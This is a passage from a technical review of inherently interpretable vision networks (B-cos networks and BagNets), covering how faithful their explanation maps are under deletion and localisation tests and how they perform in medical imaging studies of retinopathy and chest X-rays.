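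| Zero-shot accuracy | Original CLIP | Converted with ImageNet | Converted with CC3M | Text2Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60% | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| Pet breeds | 86% | 83% | 80% | 69% |
| Flower species | 66% | 58% | 56% | 7% |
| Car models | 54% | 37% | 35% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 35% | 21% | 32% | 5% |
| Handwritten digits | 58% | 38% | 38% | 17% |

The converted encoders are clearly better than the simple translation, but they don't keep all of CLIP's abilities. They do well on the kinds of object common in their training images and lose a good deal of accuracy on car models and digits. Judged by ImageNet accuracy alone, the conversion would seem to lose almost nothing. CLIP originally learned from far more images than either training set contains, so the losses are what one would expect if a converted encoder can recover only the abilities its training images cover.

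When Arya and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the embeddings, accuracy fell less. On car models, the encoder converted with ImageNet reached 71%, compared with 80% for the original. The converted encoder's embeddings evidently still contain much of the information but no longer match the text embeddings as well.

The converted CLIP's explanations show which pixels make an image similar to a text such as "a photo of a cow". Arya and colleagues scored them by measuring how much of the positive attribution fell inside a box drawn around the object. These explanations scored higher than Grad-CAM explanations of the original CLIP, but the attribution was still widely spread.

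They got much sharper maps by changing what they explained. CLIP's last layer forms the image embedding as a weighted average of vectors from different positions. Arya and colleagues replaced its weights with

cos^p(t, v_i)

where t is the text embedding, v_i is the vector at position i, and p is a number the user chooses. As p grows, the positions most similar to the text dominate. The resulting pictures are detailed and well placed, but they explain this new average and not the embedding that CLIP uses to classify the image. They are useful for finding a cow in a photograph, and less so for finding out why CLIP chose "cow".

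The conversion takes a lot of compute in absolute terms. An ImageNet run took one or two days on four graphics processors (eight for transformers), and a 90-epoch run on CC3M took 28 days.

### Other networks since 2025

Since then, researchers have mostly applied B-cos layers to other kinds of training and data rather than to much larger image classifiers. Gairola and colleagues trained B-cos image networks with self-supervised methods, including DINO, and found that the networks kept their accuracy and readable explanations. They also found that replacing the usual linear classifier on top with two or three B-cos layers improved both accuracy and localisation.

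Outside image classification, Wang and colleagues converted BERT, a language model, to a B-cos network and fine-tuned it for classification in a single step. Accuracy fell by about 1 point or less on news topics and hate speech, but by 4.2 points on film reviews. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* builds B-cos layers into a text-to-image generator, and Groß and colleagues followed with B-cos graph networks in 2026.

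*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer to a frozen B-cos image classifier that breaks its features down into thousands of possible concepts, of which only 8 to 32 are active at any position. The network's later layers receive only the features rebuilt from the active concepts. This rebuilding loses some information, and ImageNet accuracy falls by up to 3 points, in addition to any accuracy already lost by using a B-cos network. In return, each logit is an exact sum of contributions from concepts as well as from pixels, at least in the convolutional versions, which have no positional embeddings.

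## Testing whether the explanations are faithful

In the grid pointing game, a B-cos ResNet-50 puts about 90% of its positive attribution on the right image, and its contributions add up exactly to the logit. Neither fact tells us what would happen if we covered part of the image. Papers on interpretable networks use the word "faithful" for at least three different claims:

- Completeness: the contributions add up to the logit.
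- Localisation: the attribution falls on the object that belongs to the class.
- Removal: the attribution of a region predicts how the logit changes when the region is removed.

When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues write that B-cos explanations "faithfully reproduce the output logits", they mean completeness. Böhle and colleagues used the word in the same sense in 2022 for the linear summary of a B-cos network. Groß and colleagues say their graph networks are faithful by construction, and use a separate word, plausibility, for agreement with a known correct answer.

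Many users probably expect an explanation to predict how the score would change if part of the image were removed. A doctor who learns that a shadow on an X-ray raised the score for pneumonia will expect a lower score without the shadow.

### One unit that separates the claims

A single B-cos unit is enough to show that removal doesn't follow from the other two claims. Take the unit with weights (1, 0) and B = 2 again. For a positive first input, its output is

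x₁² / √(x₁² + x₂²)

For the input (3, 4), the unit outputs 1.8 and its input-dependent weights are (0.6, 0), so the second input contributes 0. Yet, as noted earlier, setting that input to 0 raises the output to 3. The contributions add up to the output, and all the attribution falls on the input the unit responds to, but the explanation doesn't show the effect of removing the second input because it holds the cosine fixed.

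Input×Gradient divides the same output differently. The gradient at (3, 4) is (0.984, −0.288), and multiplying it by the inputs gives 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8.

| | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Input×Gradient | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Drop in output when removed | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The drops add up to 0.6, so no explanation whose contributions add up to 1.8 can match both drops. The two inputs interact, and a list with one number per input cannot represent that interaction.

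This unit is an unfavourable case because its weights are poorly aligned with its input. If the weights are instead (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, the output is 5 and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 2.44 and 3.92, so the contributions are too small but rank the inputs correctly. Better alignment may therefore make B-cos maps a better guide to the effect of removing inputs, though we can't tell from a two-input example how much it helps in a deep network.

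*SIC* (2025), which describes a similarity-based image classifier with B-cos explanations, argues that these explanations satisfy six axioms from the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients. The argument treats W(x) as fixed, which makes the model linear and the axioms easy to satisfy, but removing part of an image also changes W(x).

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a more general warning. It covers attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, that are complete and that treat each feature as if it stood alone when a model has no interactions between features. For moderately rich classes of model, someone using such a method can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at predicting how the model would behave on changed inputs, unless they make strong further assumptions. The theorem concerns what a method guarantees across a whole class of models,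 so a particular network's maps may still predict the effects of removal well, but we have to test whether they do.

### Removing parts from synthetic birds

Removing things from photographs is awkward because a bird with a grey square over its beak is unlike anything in the training set. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by rendering cartoon-like birds in 3D, so researchers can render the same scene again without the beak, for example. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and each of the 50 species has its own combination of designs for these parts.

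They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts. In half of the 50,000 training images, they removed a random number of parts and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. When removing a part lowers a logit, the drop should therefore reflect the lost evidence rather than the image being unlike those seen in training.

Three scores, each between 0 and 1, measure different aspects of an explanation:

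- Coverage checks whether the parts marked as important are enough to keep the prediction, and whether deleting them changes it. It also penalises marking parts that don't matter. Hesse and colleagues call this "completeness", but it has nothing to do with contributions adding up.
- Correctness compares the ranking of the five parts by attribution with their ranking by the drop in the logit when each is removed. If ρ is the rank correlation, the score is 1/2 + ρ/2, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.
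- Contrastivity uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird. The explanation for each species should put more weight on that species' own two parts.

| Network | Explanation | Coverage | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Its own | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Its own | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
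| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ProtoPNet | Its own | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet-33 has the best mean of all 24 combinations of network and explanation. The B-cos network has a better mean than the other methods on a ResNet-50, but it leads Integrated Gradients by only 0.01. This lead means little, because the mean changed by up to 0.039 when Hesse and colleagues trained some of the ordinary networks a second time. The B-cos network's advantage in correctness (0.69 against 0.59) is more convincing, but it does clearly worse than Integrated Gradients on contrastivity.

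The B-cos network was also slightly less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 (96% against 100%) and more easily affected by the background. Removing a background object lowered the B-cos network's logit by 5% or more in 13% of cases, but almost never lowered the ResNet-50's logit by that much.

Correctness was weak for every method. BagNet-33's score of 0.76 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.52, about what a map would get if it swapped the most important part with the third and the fourth with the fifth. RISE on a vision transformer scored highest, at 0.79. RISE hides random regions of the image many times and records the output, so it already measures something close to the effect of removing parts. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because the methods may be bad at ranking parts, or because an attribution map may be too simple a description of the network.

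The second explanation can't account for all of BagNet-33's errors, because the model's logit is a sum over patches. Some of the errors probably come from the blur in its heatmaps, since beaks and eyes are small.

ProtoPNet's result is a reason for caution about interpretable designs in general. The network explains a decision by matching parts of the image to the training patches, or prototypes, they resemble. Its correctness score of 0.24 is worse than that of a random ranking, and about a quarter of the image patches it highlighted didn't touch any part of the bird.

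### Deleting one square of a photograph

The birds are simple and the background carries no information about the species, so the results may not transfer to photographs. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, brought the same idea to ImageNet. They divide each image into 16 squares, blank one square at a time and record how far the logit of the correct class falls. The in-domain single-deletion score is

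(1/N) Σₙ r(aₙ, dₙ)

where N is the number of images, aₙ lists the total attribution in each of the 16 squares of image n, dₙ lists the 16 drops in the logit, and r is the rank correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means that the map always orders the squares correctly, and a random order scores 0 on average.

"In-domain" refers to fine-tuning before the test. Hesse and colleagues train each network for another 30 epochs on ImageNet, with one random square blanked in half of the images. Intact and altered images also have equal weight in the test, which compares an intact image with each of its 16 altered versions. Because the square is chosen at random, its position gives the network no hint about the class.

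| Network | Explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Its own | 0.797 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Its own | 0.314 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.255 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.236 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50 | Input×Gradient | 0.070 |

BagNet-33 does best by a wide margin. The B-cos network beats every post-hoc method tested on the ResNet-50, but its result is much closer to theirs than to BagNet-33's. When a B-cos map shows that one square contributed more than another, removing the first square often doesn't lower the logit more than removing the second.

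The ranking of methods seems robust, since it hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned with other random seeds, replaced the blank squares with noise or a blurred version of the image, or used 4 or 64 squares instead of 16. But the fine-tuning itself matters a good deal. Grad-CAM was the best post-hoc method on the ResNet-50 without it, scoring 0.342, but fell behind Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline once the model was fine-tuned.

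Fine-tuning might also change the network whose explanations are being tested. The change looks small for ResNet-50, whose probabilities for the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, while those of the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differ by 0.133. The effect is less clear for the other two networks in the table. BagNet-33's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.4%, so the tested model differs somewhat from the one Brendel and Bethge released.

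The B-cos network may not have adapted fully to blank squares. Hesse and colleagues measured accuracy with the most damaging square of each image blanked. Fine-tuning raised this accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0% for ResNet-50, but only from 34.1% to 38.3% for the B-cos network. The smaller gain could also mean that the B-cos network's evidence is concentrated in fewer places. But if blank squares still disturb the network in other ways, its score of 0.314 understates how well its maps reflect the evidence it uses.

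### The trade-off with accuracy

In the study, more accurate networks tended to have lower scores for their best available explanation. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. Their scores also fell as ResNets became wider or deeper, from 18 to 152 layers. For the same gain in accuracy, making a ResNet deeper reduced explanation quality more than making it wider did.

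A plausible reason is that distant parts of the image interact more strongly in deeper and more accurate networks, as Brendel and Bethge found in their masking experiment. The more the squares interact, the less we can learn from a single number per square about the effect of deleting one.

But the score can improve with only a small loss of accuracy. After fine-tuning, the B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.06 higher than the ordinary one, with an accuracy of 75.8% compared with 76.9%. Removing batch normalisation from a ResNet-50 improved the scores of all the methods, and removing the remaining biases improved nearly all of them further. The version without either had an accuracy of 73.3%. BagNet-33 gains much more in score, but its accuracy is 8.5 points below the ResNet-50's.

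### Does the test favour additive models?

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that single-deletion tests compare an explanation with a simplified model that processes each feature independently, which the real network may not do. A BagNet comes close to meeting this assumption, because deleting a square changes only the patches that overlap it, and those changes are added together.

Even so, a BagNet doesn't automatically get a perfect score. A 56-pixel square in the middle of the image overlaps 121 of BagNet-33's 576 patches, but only 49 of those patches are centred inside it. If the heatmap places each patch's score at its centre, more than half of the affected patches count towards neighbouring squares. Patches in the blanked area also still produce logits. These two effects may well explain most of the gap between 0.797 and 1.

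Other networks can also score highly on this test. If you blank each of the 16 squares in turn and use the 16 drops as the attribution map, the map will score exactly 1 for any network, however strongly its features interact. B-cos maps score lower because they record each square's share of the network's sum for the intact image, rather than the drop caused by blanking that square.

But a map made from the drops can also mislead. In the earlier example, the network adds 4 to the "tabby cat" logit if at least one eye is visible. Deleting either eye alone doesn't change the logit, so the map would give both eyes a zero and do perfectly on the test. A reader would conclude that the eyes don't matter, although covering both lowers the logit by 4. An explanation that gave each eye 2 would be more informative but would do worse on the test.

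I would not call the test unfair to B-cos networks, but it measures only how well a map shows what happens when a single square is removed. BagNet-33's maps are much better for that purpose. A low score doesn't show that a B-cos map misrepresents the sum the network computed. Deleting two or more squares together would be a natural extension of the test, and would also expose maps that merely record the effects of single deletions.

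### Why deletion scores are fragile

Older deletion tests remove many pixels in order of importance instead of one region at a time, and they usually skip the fine-tuning. The earlier comparison of BagNet heatmaps with post-hoc methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 was one such test. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) evaluated more than 15 attribution methods on one ResNet-50, using 11 baselines, or replacements for the deleted pixels, including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one baseline to another.

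The problem arises even in a linear model, where each input's effect is easy to see. For example, if the logit is 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the logit by 2 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ matters more. But adding the same amount of noise to each input changes the logit twice as much through x₁, so by that test x₁ matters more. Both rankings are correct, but the first measures the effect of removing an input and the second measures how sensitive the logit is to changes in it. Picard and colleagues prove the general version of this result. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score when the baseline is zero, while the plain gradient does when uniform noise is added.

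A related test, called insertion, starts from an image made entirely of the baseline and puts back the most important pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those used to train the network. The test therefore mostly measured how quickly a method could make the image resemble the training images again.

No replacement for the removed part of an image is neutral. Networks confidently predicted classes for images that contained only the replacement content, called a baseline. Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model can leave the evidence in place. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose computing a baseline image that makes the inputs to a network's final layer zero. This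 gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping the image familiar to the network, but each network needs its own baseline.

That matters for comparisons that include B-cos networks, because their colour encoding gives a grey or black square about as much signal as any other patch.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) raises the same two objections to deleting concepts instead of pixels: it is unclear what should replace them, and the resulting inputs are unfamiliar to the network. It therefore avoids deletion tests. For image regions, the fine-tuning used by Hesse and colleagues looks like a better response. Their ranking when deleted squares were left blank had a correlation of 0.99 with their ranking for noise and 0.96 with their ranking for blurring. They tried only these three replacements and deleted only one square at a time, but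 the result suggests that much of the instability comes from showing networks images they weren't trained to handle.

It is also hard to compare different networks with deletion tests, because a more confident network can have a different deletion curve without having better explanations. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023), from the B-cos group, therefore used only the 250 images that each network classified correctly with the most confidence. Hesse and colleagues object that such images may not be typical. Their own score avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the drops within each image.

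### What the grid pointing game measures

The grid pointing game has the advantage of not requiring deleted pixels, but it tests only which image in the grid receives the attribution. A program that found the goldfinch without using the classifier could score 100%. A map could also highlight the branch instead of the bird without lowering its score, because both are in the same cell.

The grid game can still expose bad explanations, such as those from attention rollout, which don't depend on the class. And if a convolutional network treats each cell nearly independently, strong attribution to the wrong cell has to be accounted for. But the B-cos ResNet-50 scores about 90% in the grid game and only 0.314 in the single-deletion test. Its maps reliably find the right image but are much less reliable at ranking regions within an image by the effect of removing them.

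The results for graph networks also measure localisation. On three data sets where the relevant nodes of each graph are known, the top-ranked nodes of Groß and colleagues' B-cos networks overlapped with the correct ones by 84% to 96%, compared with 57% to 83% for the best other method. This is strong evidence that the explanations find the right nodes when the network has solved the task. Groß and colleagues leave removal tests to future work.

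### Are special architectures necessary?

An ordinary network with a better post-hoc method may be enough if the goal is localisation and readability. Satkiewicz and colleagues make this case most directly. They found recognisable patterns in ordinary networks by softening the networks' switches on the way back from the logit to the pixels, and concluded that "meaningful weight-input alignment is already present in standard pretrained networks".

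Besides the ostrich pictures, they compared their method with the gradient on 1,000 ImageNet images, using three networks, four ways of computing a map and five measures. Alongside the 46 improvements, there were seven clear losses and seven inconclusive results. The most consistent gains were in localisation and in infidelity, which is the squared error when the map is used to predict how the output changes if the input is disturbed. For ResNet-50, average infidelity fell from 83.3 with the gradient to 6.0. This is a large improvement on what is, broadly, a removal test, but noisy maps with large values do very badly on this measure, so part of the gain may come simply from smaller and smoother values.

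Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, reach a similar position for vision transformers. Gairola and another of the coauthors, Schiele, have also worked on B-cos networks. Their method starts from the fact that the gradient of a dynamic linear layer has two parts:

gradient = W(x) + the effect of changes in W(x)

For the B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the gradient is (0.984, −0.288), which is the sum of W(x) = (0.6, 0) and a second part, (0.384, −0.288). DAVE discards the second part because it tends to be noisy, although in this example only that part shows any effect of the second input. DAVE then averages W(x) over 50 slightly rotated copies of the image with a little noise added, and multiplies the result by the pixel values.

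The table compares DAVE with B-cos explanations on two measures of localisation. The second is the share of attribution that falls inside a box around the object in an ordinary photograph.

| Network | Explanation | Grid game | Inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Input×Gradient | 32.7% | 55.3% |
| ViT-B | DAVE | 60.2% | 78.6% |
| DeiT III-B | DAVE | 65.8% | 82.4% |
| B-cos ViT | Its own | 79.7% | 69.4% |
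| B-cos ViT | DAVE | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| B-cos ViT with convolutions | Its own | 87.7% | 75.6% |
| B-cos ViT with convolutions | DAVE | 88.4% | 79.6% |

Whether B-cos networks localise better than ordinary transformers depends on the test. B-cos networks do far better than any ordinary transformer in the grid game, but DAVE on an ordinary transformer beats the B-cos networks' own explanations in the box test.

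DAVE also scores higher than the B-cos networks' own maps in both tests. Those maps come from the weights the network used for the image being explained, whereas DAVE averages over other images, so its map is further from the actual computation. Its higher scores are strong evidence that the tests measure localisation and not completeness.

B-cos researchers have two good replies to the claim that their architecture is unnecessary. First, softening the switches makes the explanation inexact, and Satkiewicz and colleagues also don't model the contributions of biases. Second, as *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* had already argued, an exact sum isn't enough, because for networks with hard switches it is just the noisy Input×Gradient map. So a B-cos network offers weights that are both exact and readable, while an ordinary network offers only one or the other.

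Post-hoc methods are still useful. Someone who has to explain a network already in use can't choose its architecture, and many users only want to know roughly where the evidence lies. For them, the new methods narrow the gap considerably. It is still unclear how the approaches compare on removal tests, because Satkiewicz and colleagues tested no B-cos networks, and the deletion curves that Wróbel and colleagues discuss, in which DAVE does best, are for two ordinary transformers without fine-tuning. Running all three kinds of map through the in-domain single-deletion test would be a fairer comparison.

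### Criticism and attacks

Most direct criticism of B-cos explanations has concerned their appearance. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks* (Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2025) reports severe aliasing artefacts in the explanation maps of standard B-cos models. These artefacts can mislead a radiologist even when they are a correct part of the sum that gives the model's output.

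Someone might also manipulate a network's explanations deliberately. *Birds look like cars* (2025), an adversarial study of interpretable networks, describes earlier attacks that broke ProtoPNet with altered images and poisoned training data. It also describes attacks that change a model's reasoning while keeping its accuracy high. Completeness doesn't obviously protect B-cos networks against either kind of attack, because many different maps add up to the same logit. The networks that took their positive evidence from the image border learned this by accident, and their maps were exact. A dishonest developer might be able to train a network to do the same on purpose.

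There is little evidence about B-cos networks themselves. An informal blog post, *A Quick Look at B-cos Nets' Adversarial Robustness*, tested several models against attacks that make small changes to the image. Under the strongest attack, a B-cos ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 15.0%, which was still higher than that of the adversarially trained networks, but a B-cos ResNet-56's fell to zero. These figures measure how well the predictions withstand attack. An attack on the explanation would try to change the heatmap without changing the prediction, and a network that resists the first kind of attack may not resist the second.

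## Using these models to find what has been learned

Tests of faithfulness don't measure whether an explanation helps its reader, who wants to know what a model relies on and perhaps to change it. Much of the evidence on whether BagNets and B-cos networks help with this comes from medicine, where a specialist can check what a heatmap highlights.

### Small lesions in the retina

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. Its early signs are tiny bulges in the vessels, spots of bleeding and fatty deposits, scattered across the back of the eye. A BagNet is well suited to detecting the disease because a 33-pixel patch of a 512-pixel photograph can hold a whole lesion, and the arrangement of early lesions matters little.

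Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, found that an ordinary BagNet still gave cluttered maps, with positive scores all over healthy tissue. They added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ |ℓ_c(p)|

The sum runs over all patches p and classes c, and ℓ_c(p) is the logit of patch p for class c. Every non-zero patch logit now adds to the loss, so the network learns to keep it near zero unless it improves the prediction enough. The penalty changes the model, not just the map, so the sparser map is still an exact account of the class logit.

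For detecting moderate or worse disease, accuracy was 94.2% for a ResNet-50, 93.6% for the ordinary BagNet and 92.8% for the sparse one. The share of diseased eyes that each model caught, which matters more in screening, fell further, from 81.0% to 77.9% and 75.0%. In return, the share of positive-scoring patches that contained a lesion rose from 22% to 79%, on 15 images that an ophthalmologist had annotated. When she re-examined the apparent false alarms, she decided that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed, though she may have been more inclined to see one the second time.

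The sparse model also failed to identify any severe cases when classifying disease into five grades, and it graded 95% of them as moderate. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that its architecture wasn't designed for the larger lesions of the later stages. But the ordinary BagNet uses patches of the same size and graded 52% of the severe cases correctly, so the sparsity penalty seems to explain much of the failure. Severe cases made up only 3% of the images, and a network penalised for using evidence may minimise its total loss by ignoring a rare class. Overall accuracy was only slightly lower than the ordinary BagNet's (85.0% against 86.4%). The failure was visible in a table of true and predicted grades, which can be made for any classifier, even an opaque one.

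*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds attention to a BagNet to let it use evidence from a wider area. The model still produces one heatmap per grade, but because attention lets patches exchange information, a high score at one position no longer guarantees that the evidence is there.

### Six ophthalmologists and twelve boxes

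In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse BagNet on 34,350 photographs to detect retinopathy at any stage, including the mild stage that specialists often miss. The BagNet classified 90.6% of the test images correctly and detected 70.9% of diseased eyes, compared with 91.4% and 76.5% for a ResNet-50. On ten data sets from other sources, each model was more accurate on five.

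The network was trained without lesion locations, yet 94% of the regions it scored highest contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked. For Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based method applied to the ResNet-50, the figure was 66%. Two clinicians also examined 30 images that the BagNet had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. The highlighted patches typically showed real abnormalities that were too few or too slight for a diagnosis. These results are good evidence that the model had learned to detect lesions rather than some quirk of the cameras.

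Six ophthalmologists then graded photographs as healthy or diseased under three conditions: without the model's help, with its prediction and confidence, and with its prediction, confidence and up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches. Each condition had 20 healthy images, 20 with mild disease and 20 with moderate disease.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
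| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The difference between the last two columns is the value of the explanation. The boxes clearly saved time (about a quarter), presumably because the doctors no longer had to search the whole photograph. Their effect on accuracy is uncertain. Even the 12-point gain on mild disease could be due to chance (p = 0.13), and the overall gain was under 3 points.

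Djoumessi and colleagues chose the images so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. A doctor who copied its answers would therefore have scored 75%, about what the doctors achieved with the prediction alone. On the images the model got wrong, neither kind of help made a significant difference, so the study gives no sign that the boxes helped anyone catch the model's mistakes. But with only 15 such images per condition, it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Three of the six doctors were also coauthors.

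The study measured how well the doctors diagnosed, which is what matters to a hospital. It did not measure whether they understood the model's decisions any better afterward.

### The grid in the chest X-rays

B-cos maps of chest X-rays show a regular grid over the evidence, a problem Kleinmann and colleagues had already described. Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, trace the grid to the layers that shrink the feature maps. A convolution with stride 2 gives the same result as computing an output at every position and then discarding every second one in each direction.

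A single row of pixels shows how this produces a pattern. If the windows are three pixels wide and centred on pixels 2, 4, 6 and so on, pixel 4 lies in one window and pixel 5 lies in two. With equal weights, pixel 5 contributes twice as much as pixel 4, even if the row is uniform. In two dimensions, the same imbalance forms a grid. The heatmap is accurate, because the network does give those pixels more weight.

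Discarding positions also distorts the features. If a row of outputs reads 1, 0, 1, 0, keeping the odd positions gives 1, 1 and keeping the even ones gives 0, 0. The fine stripe becomes a flat area, and a shift of one pixel changes its brightness. This effect, called aliasing, also makes striped shirts shimmer on television. In a B-cos network, the distorted features change the cosines in later layers, so the pattern also enters W(x) through those cosines.

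The remedy is to blur the outputs before discarding any. If each output is first replaced by half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the stripe becomes 0.5 everywhere, whichever positions are kept. The contributions even out too, because a kept position counts once with weight 1/2 and a discarded one counts twice with weight 1/4. Arya and colleagues tried two methods. BlurPool blurs in this way, while ASAP converts the feature map into frequencies and removes those too fine for the smaller grid. Both are fixed weighted sums with no added constants, so the contributions still add up to the logit. Blurring the finished heatmap would also have hidden the grid, but the heatmap would no longer have shown the contributions the network used.

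The table gives results for ResNet-50 on two collections of X-rays, one labelled for pneumonia and one for 14 findings. Mean average precision measures how well a model ranks images that show a finding above those that don't.

| Version | Pneumonia: accuracy | Pneumonia: cases detected | Pneumonia: overlap with radiologists' boxes | Pneumonia: positive attribution inside boxes | 14 findings: mean average precision |
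|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5% | 50.6% | – | – | 50.6% |
| B-cos | 80.5% | 74.8% | 4.7% | 24.1% | 53.5% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | 79.2% | 79.2% | 10.6% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| B-cos with ASAP | 79.9% | 77.5% | 9.6% | 21.1% | 47.6% |

On pneumonia, removing the grid lowered accuracy by about a point. The much higher detection rate of the B-cos networks depends on showing them pneumonia cases more often during training. Without this extra exposure, all three B-cos versions reached 84.1% accuracy and detected 55% to 56% of cases, about the same as the ordinary network. On the 14 findings, producing the cleaner maps led to a loss of nearly 6 points, but only about 2 when the training images were altered more heavily.

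Of the two measures of localisation, overlap doubled, while the share of positive attribution inside the boxes fell. Overlap counts only the parts of the map above half its maximum, and few pixels on a dotted map pass that threshold, so some of the improvement probably comes from smoothness rather than better placement. A radiologist may well prefer the smoother maps, but establishing that would take a reader study like the one on retinas.

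### Splitting a logit into concepts

Even a clean heatmap shows only where the evidence is. *FaCT*, the concept-based B-cos classifier introduced earlier, is meant to show what the network found there too. Its concept layer is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each feature vector x as Σₖ u_k v_k, where v_k is a learned vector for concept k and u_k = max(0, w_k · x), with no bias, is the concept's strength. The layer keeps only the few largest of the 8,192 or 16,384 strengths and sets the rest to zero.

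The earlier and later layers are both dynamic linear, so each strength u_k is a weighted sum of pixels and each logit is a weighted sum of the strengths. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the logit, and a second map shows which pixels activated it. The concepts aren't named in advance, so a person works out what each one stands for by looking at the images that activate it most.

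That works only if a concept responds to the same kind of thing every time. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues test this with DINOv2, the self-supervised network that did well on the visual anagrams. For each image I, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels that activate the concept, which gives a vector e_I. The concept's consistency is

Σ s_I s_J cos(e_I, e_J), summed over pairs of different images I and J

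where s_I is image I's share of the concept's total activation. They average this over all concepts and subtract the value for a random heatmap. In one late block of a DenseNet, the score rose from 0.11 for the B-cos network's own feature maps to 0.39 for the concepts. The measure needs no hand-labelled object parts, but it makes one opaque network the judge of another. A concept that tracks something DINOv2 ignores would look inconsistent even if it were perfectly regular.

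Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered logits and accuracy faster than deleting them in order of gradient or other approximate measures, so contributions do help predict the effect of removing a concept. In one middle block, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a handful of concepts contributed to every decision, regardless of class. The B-cos networks that drew evidence from the image's edge had already shown that a large contribution doesn't have to be specific to the class being explained.

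In a study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as much easier to interpret than ordinary B-cos feature maps. Highlighting the responsible pixels raised the ratings further, by about half a point out of five for concepts from early layers. However, the published comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and concepts chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when rated again, even without highlighting. The volunteers rated only how interpretable each concept seemed, and the study did not test whether they could predict what the model would do.

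The most useful demonstration is a basketball photograph that the model labelled "volleyball". The pixel maps for the two classes do little to explain the error, but the concepts show that a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt and bare limbs count towards both classes, and that only a few concepts separate them. A developer could reasonably conclude that the model needs better evidence for telling the sports apart, though this is a single case and no one acted on it.

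Other designs use training images to explain a feature. In *COMIX*, Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025) use a B-cos network to find the features most informative about a class, look up the training images with the closest values for those features, and choose the label by a vote among those images. *This actually looks like that* adds learned prototypes to a BagNet and compares image patches with them. It detects deposits under the retina about as well as standard networks do. A reader still has to guess which property the matched regions share.

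### From finding a shortcut to removing it

Finding a bad cue is most valuable if someone can then fix the model. Researchers have used BagNets to find several such cues. In one case, fingers counted as evidence for a tench. In another, Rosenzweig and colleagues found that a car detector used trash cans and curbs. Neither group retrained the model without the cue.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, worked on the repair. They drew boxes around the objects in some training images and added a term to the loss:

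loss = classification loss − λ × (positive attribution inside the box / all positive attribution)

The network can now lower its loss by taking its evidence from the object. On a collection of everyday photographs, training with bounding boxes on 25 images raised the share of a B-cos network's attribution that fell inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points and hardly affected classification. With full annotation, B-cos networks placed 72% of their pixel-level attribution inside the boxes, compared with 56% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and also classified better.

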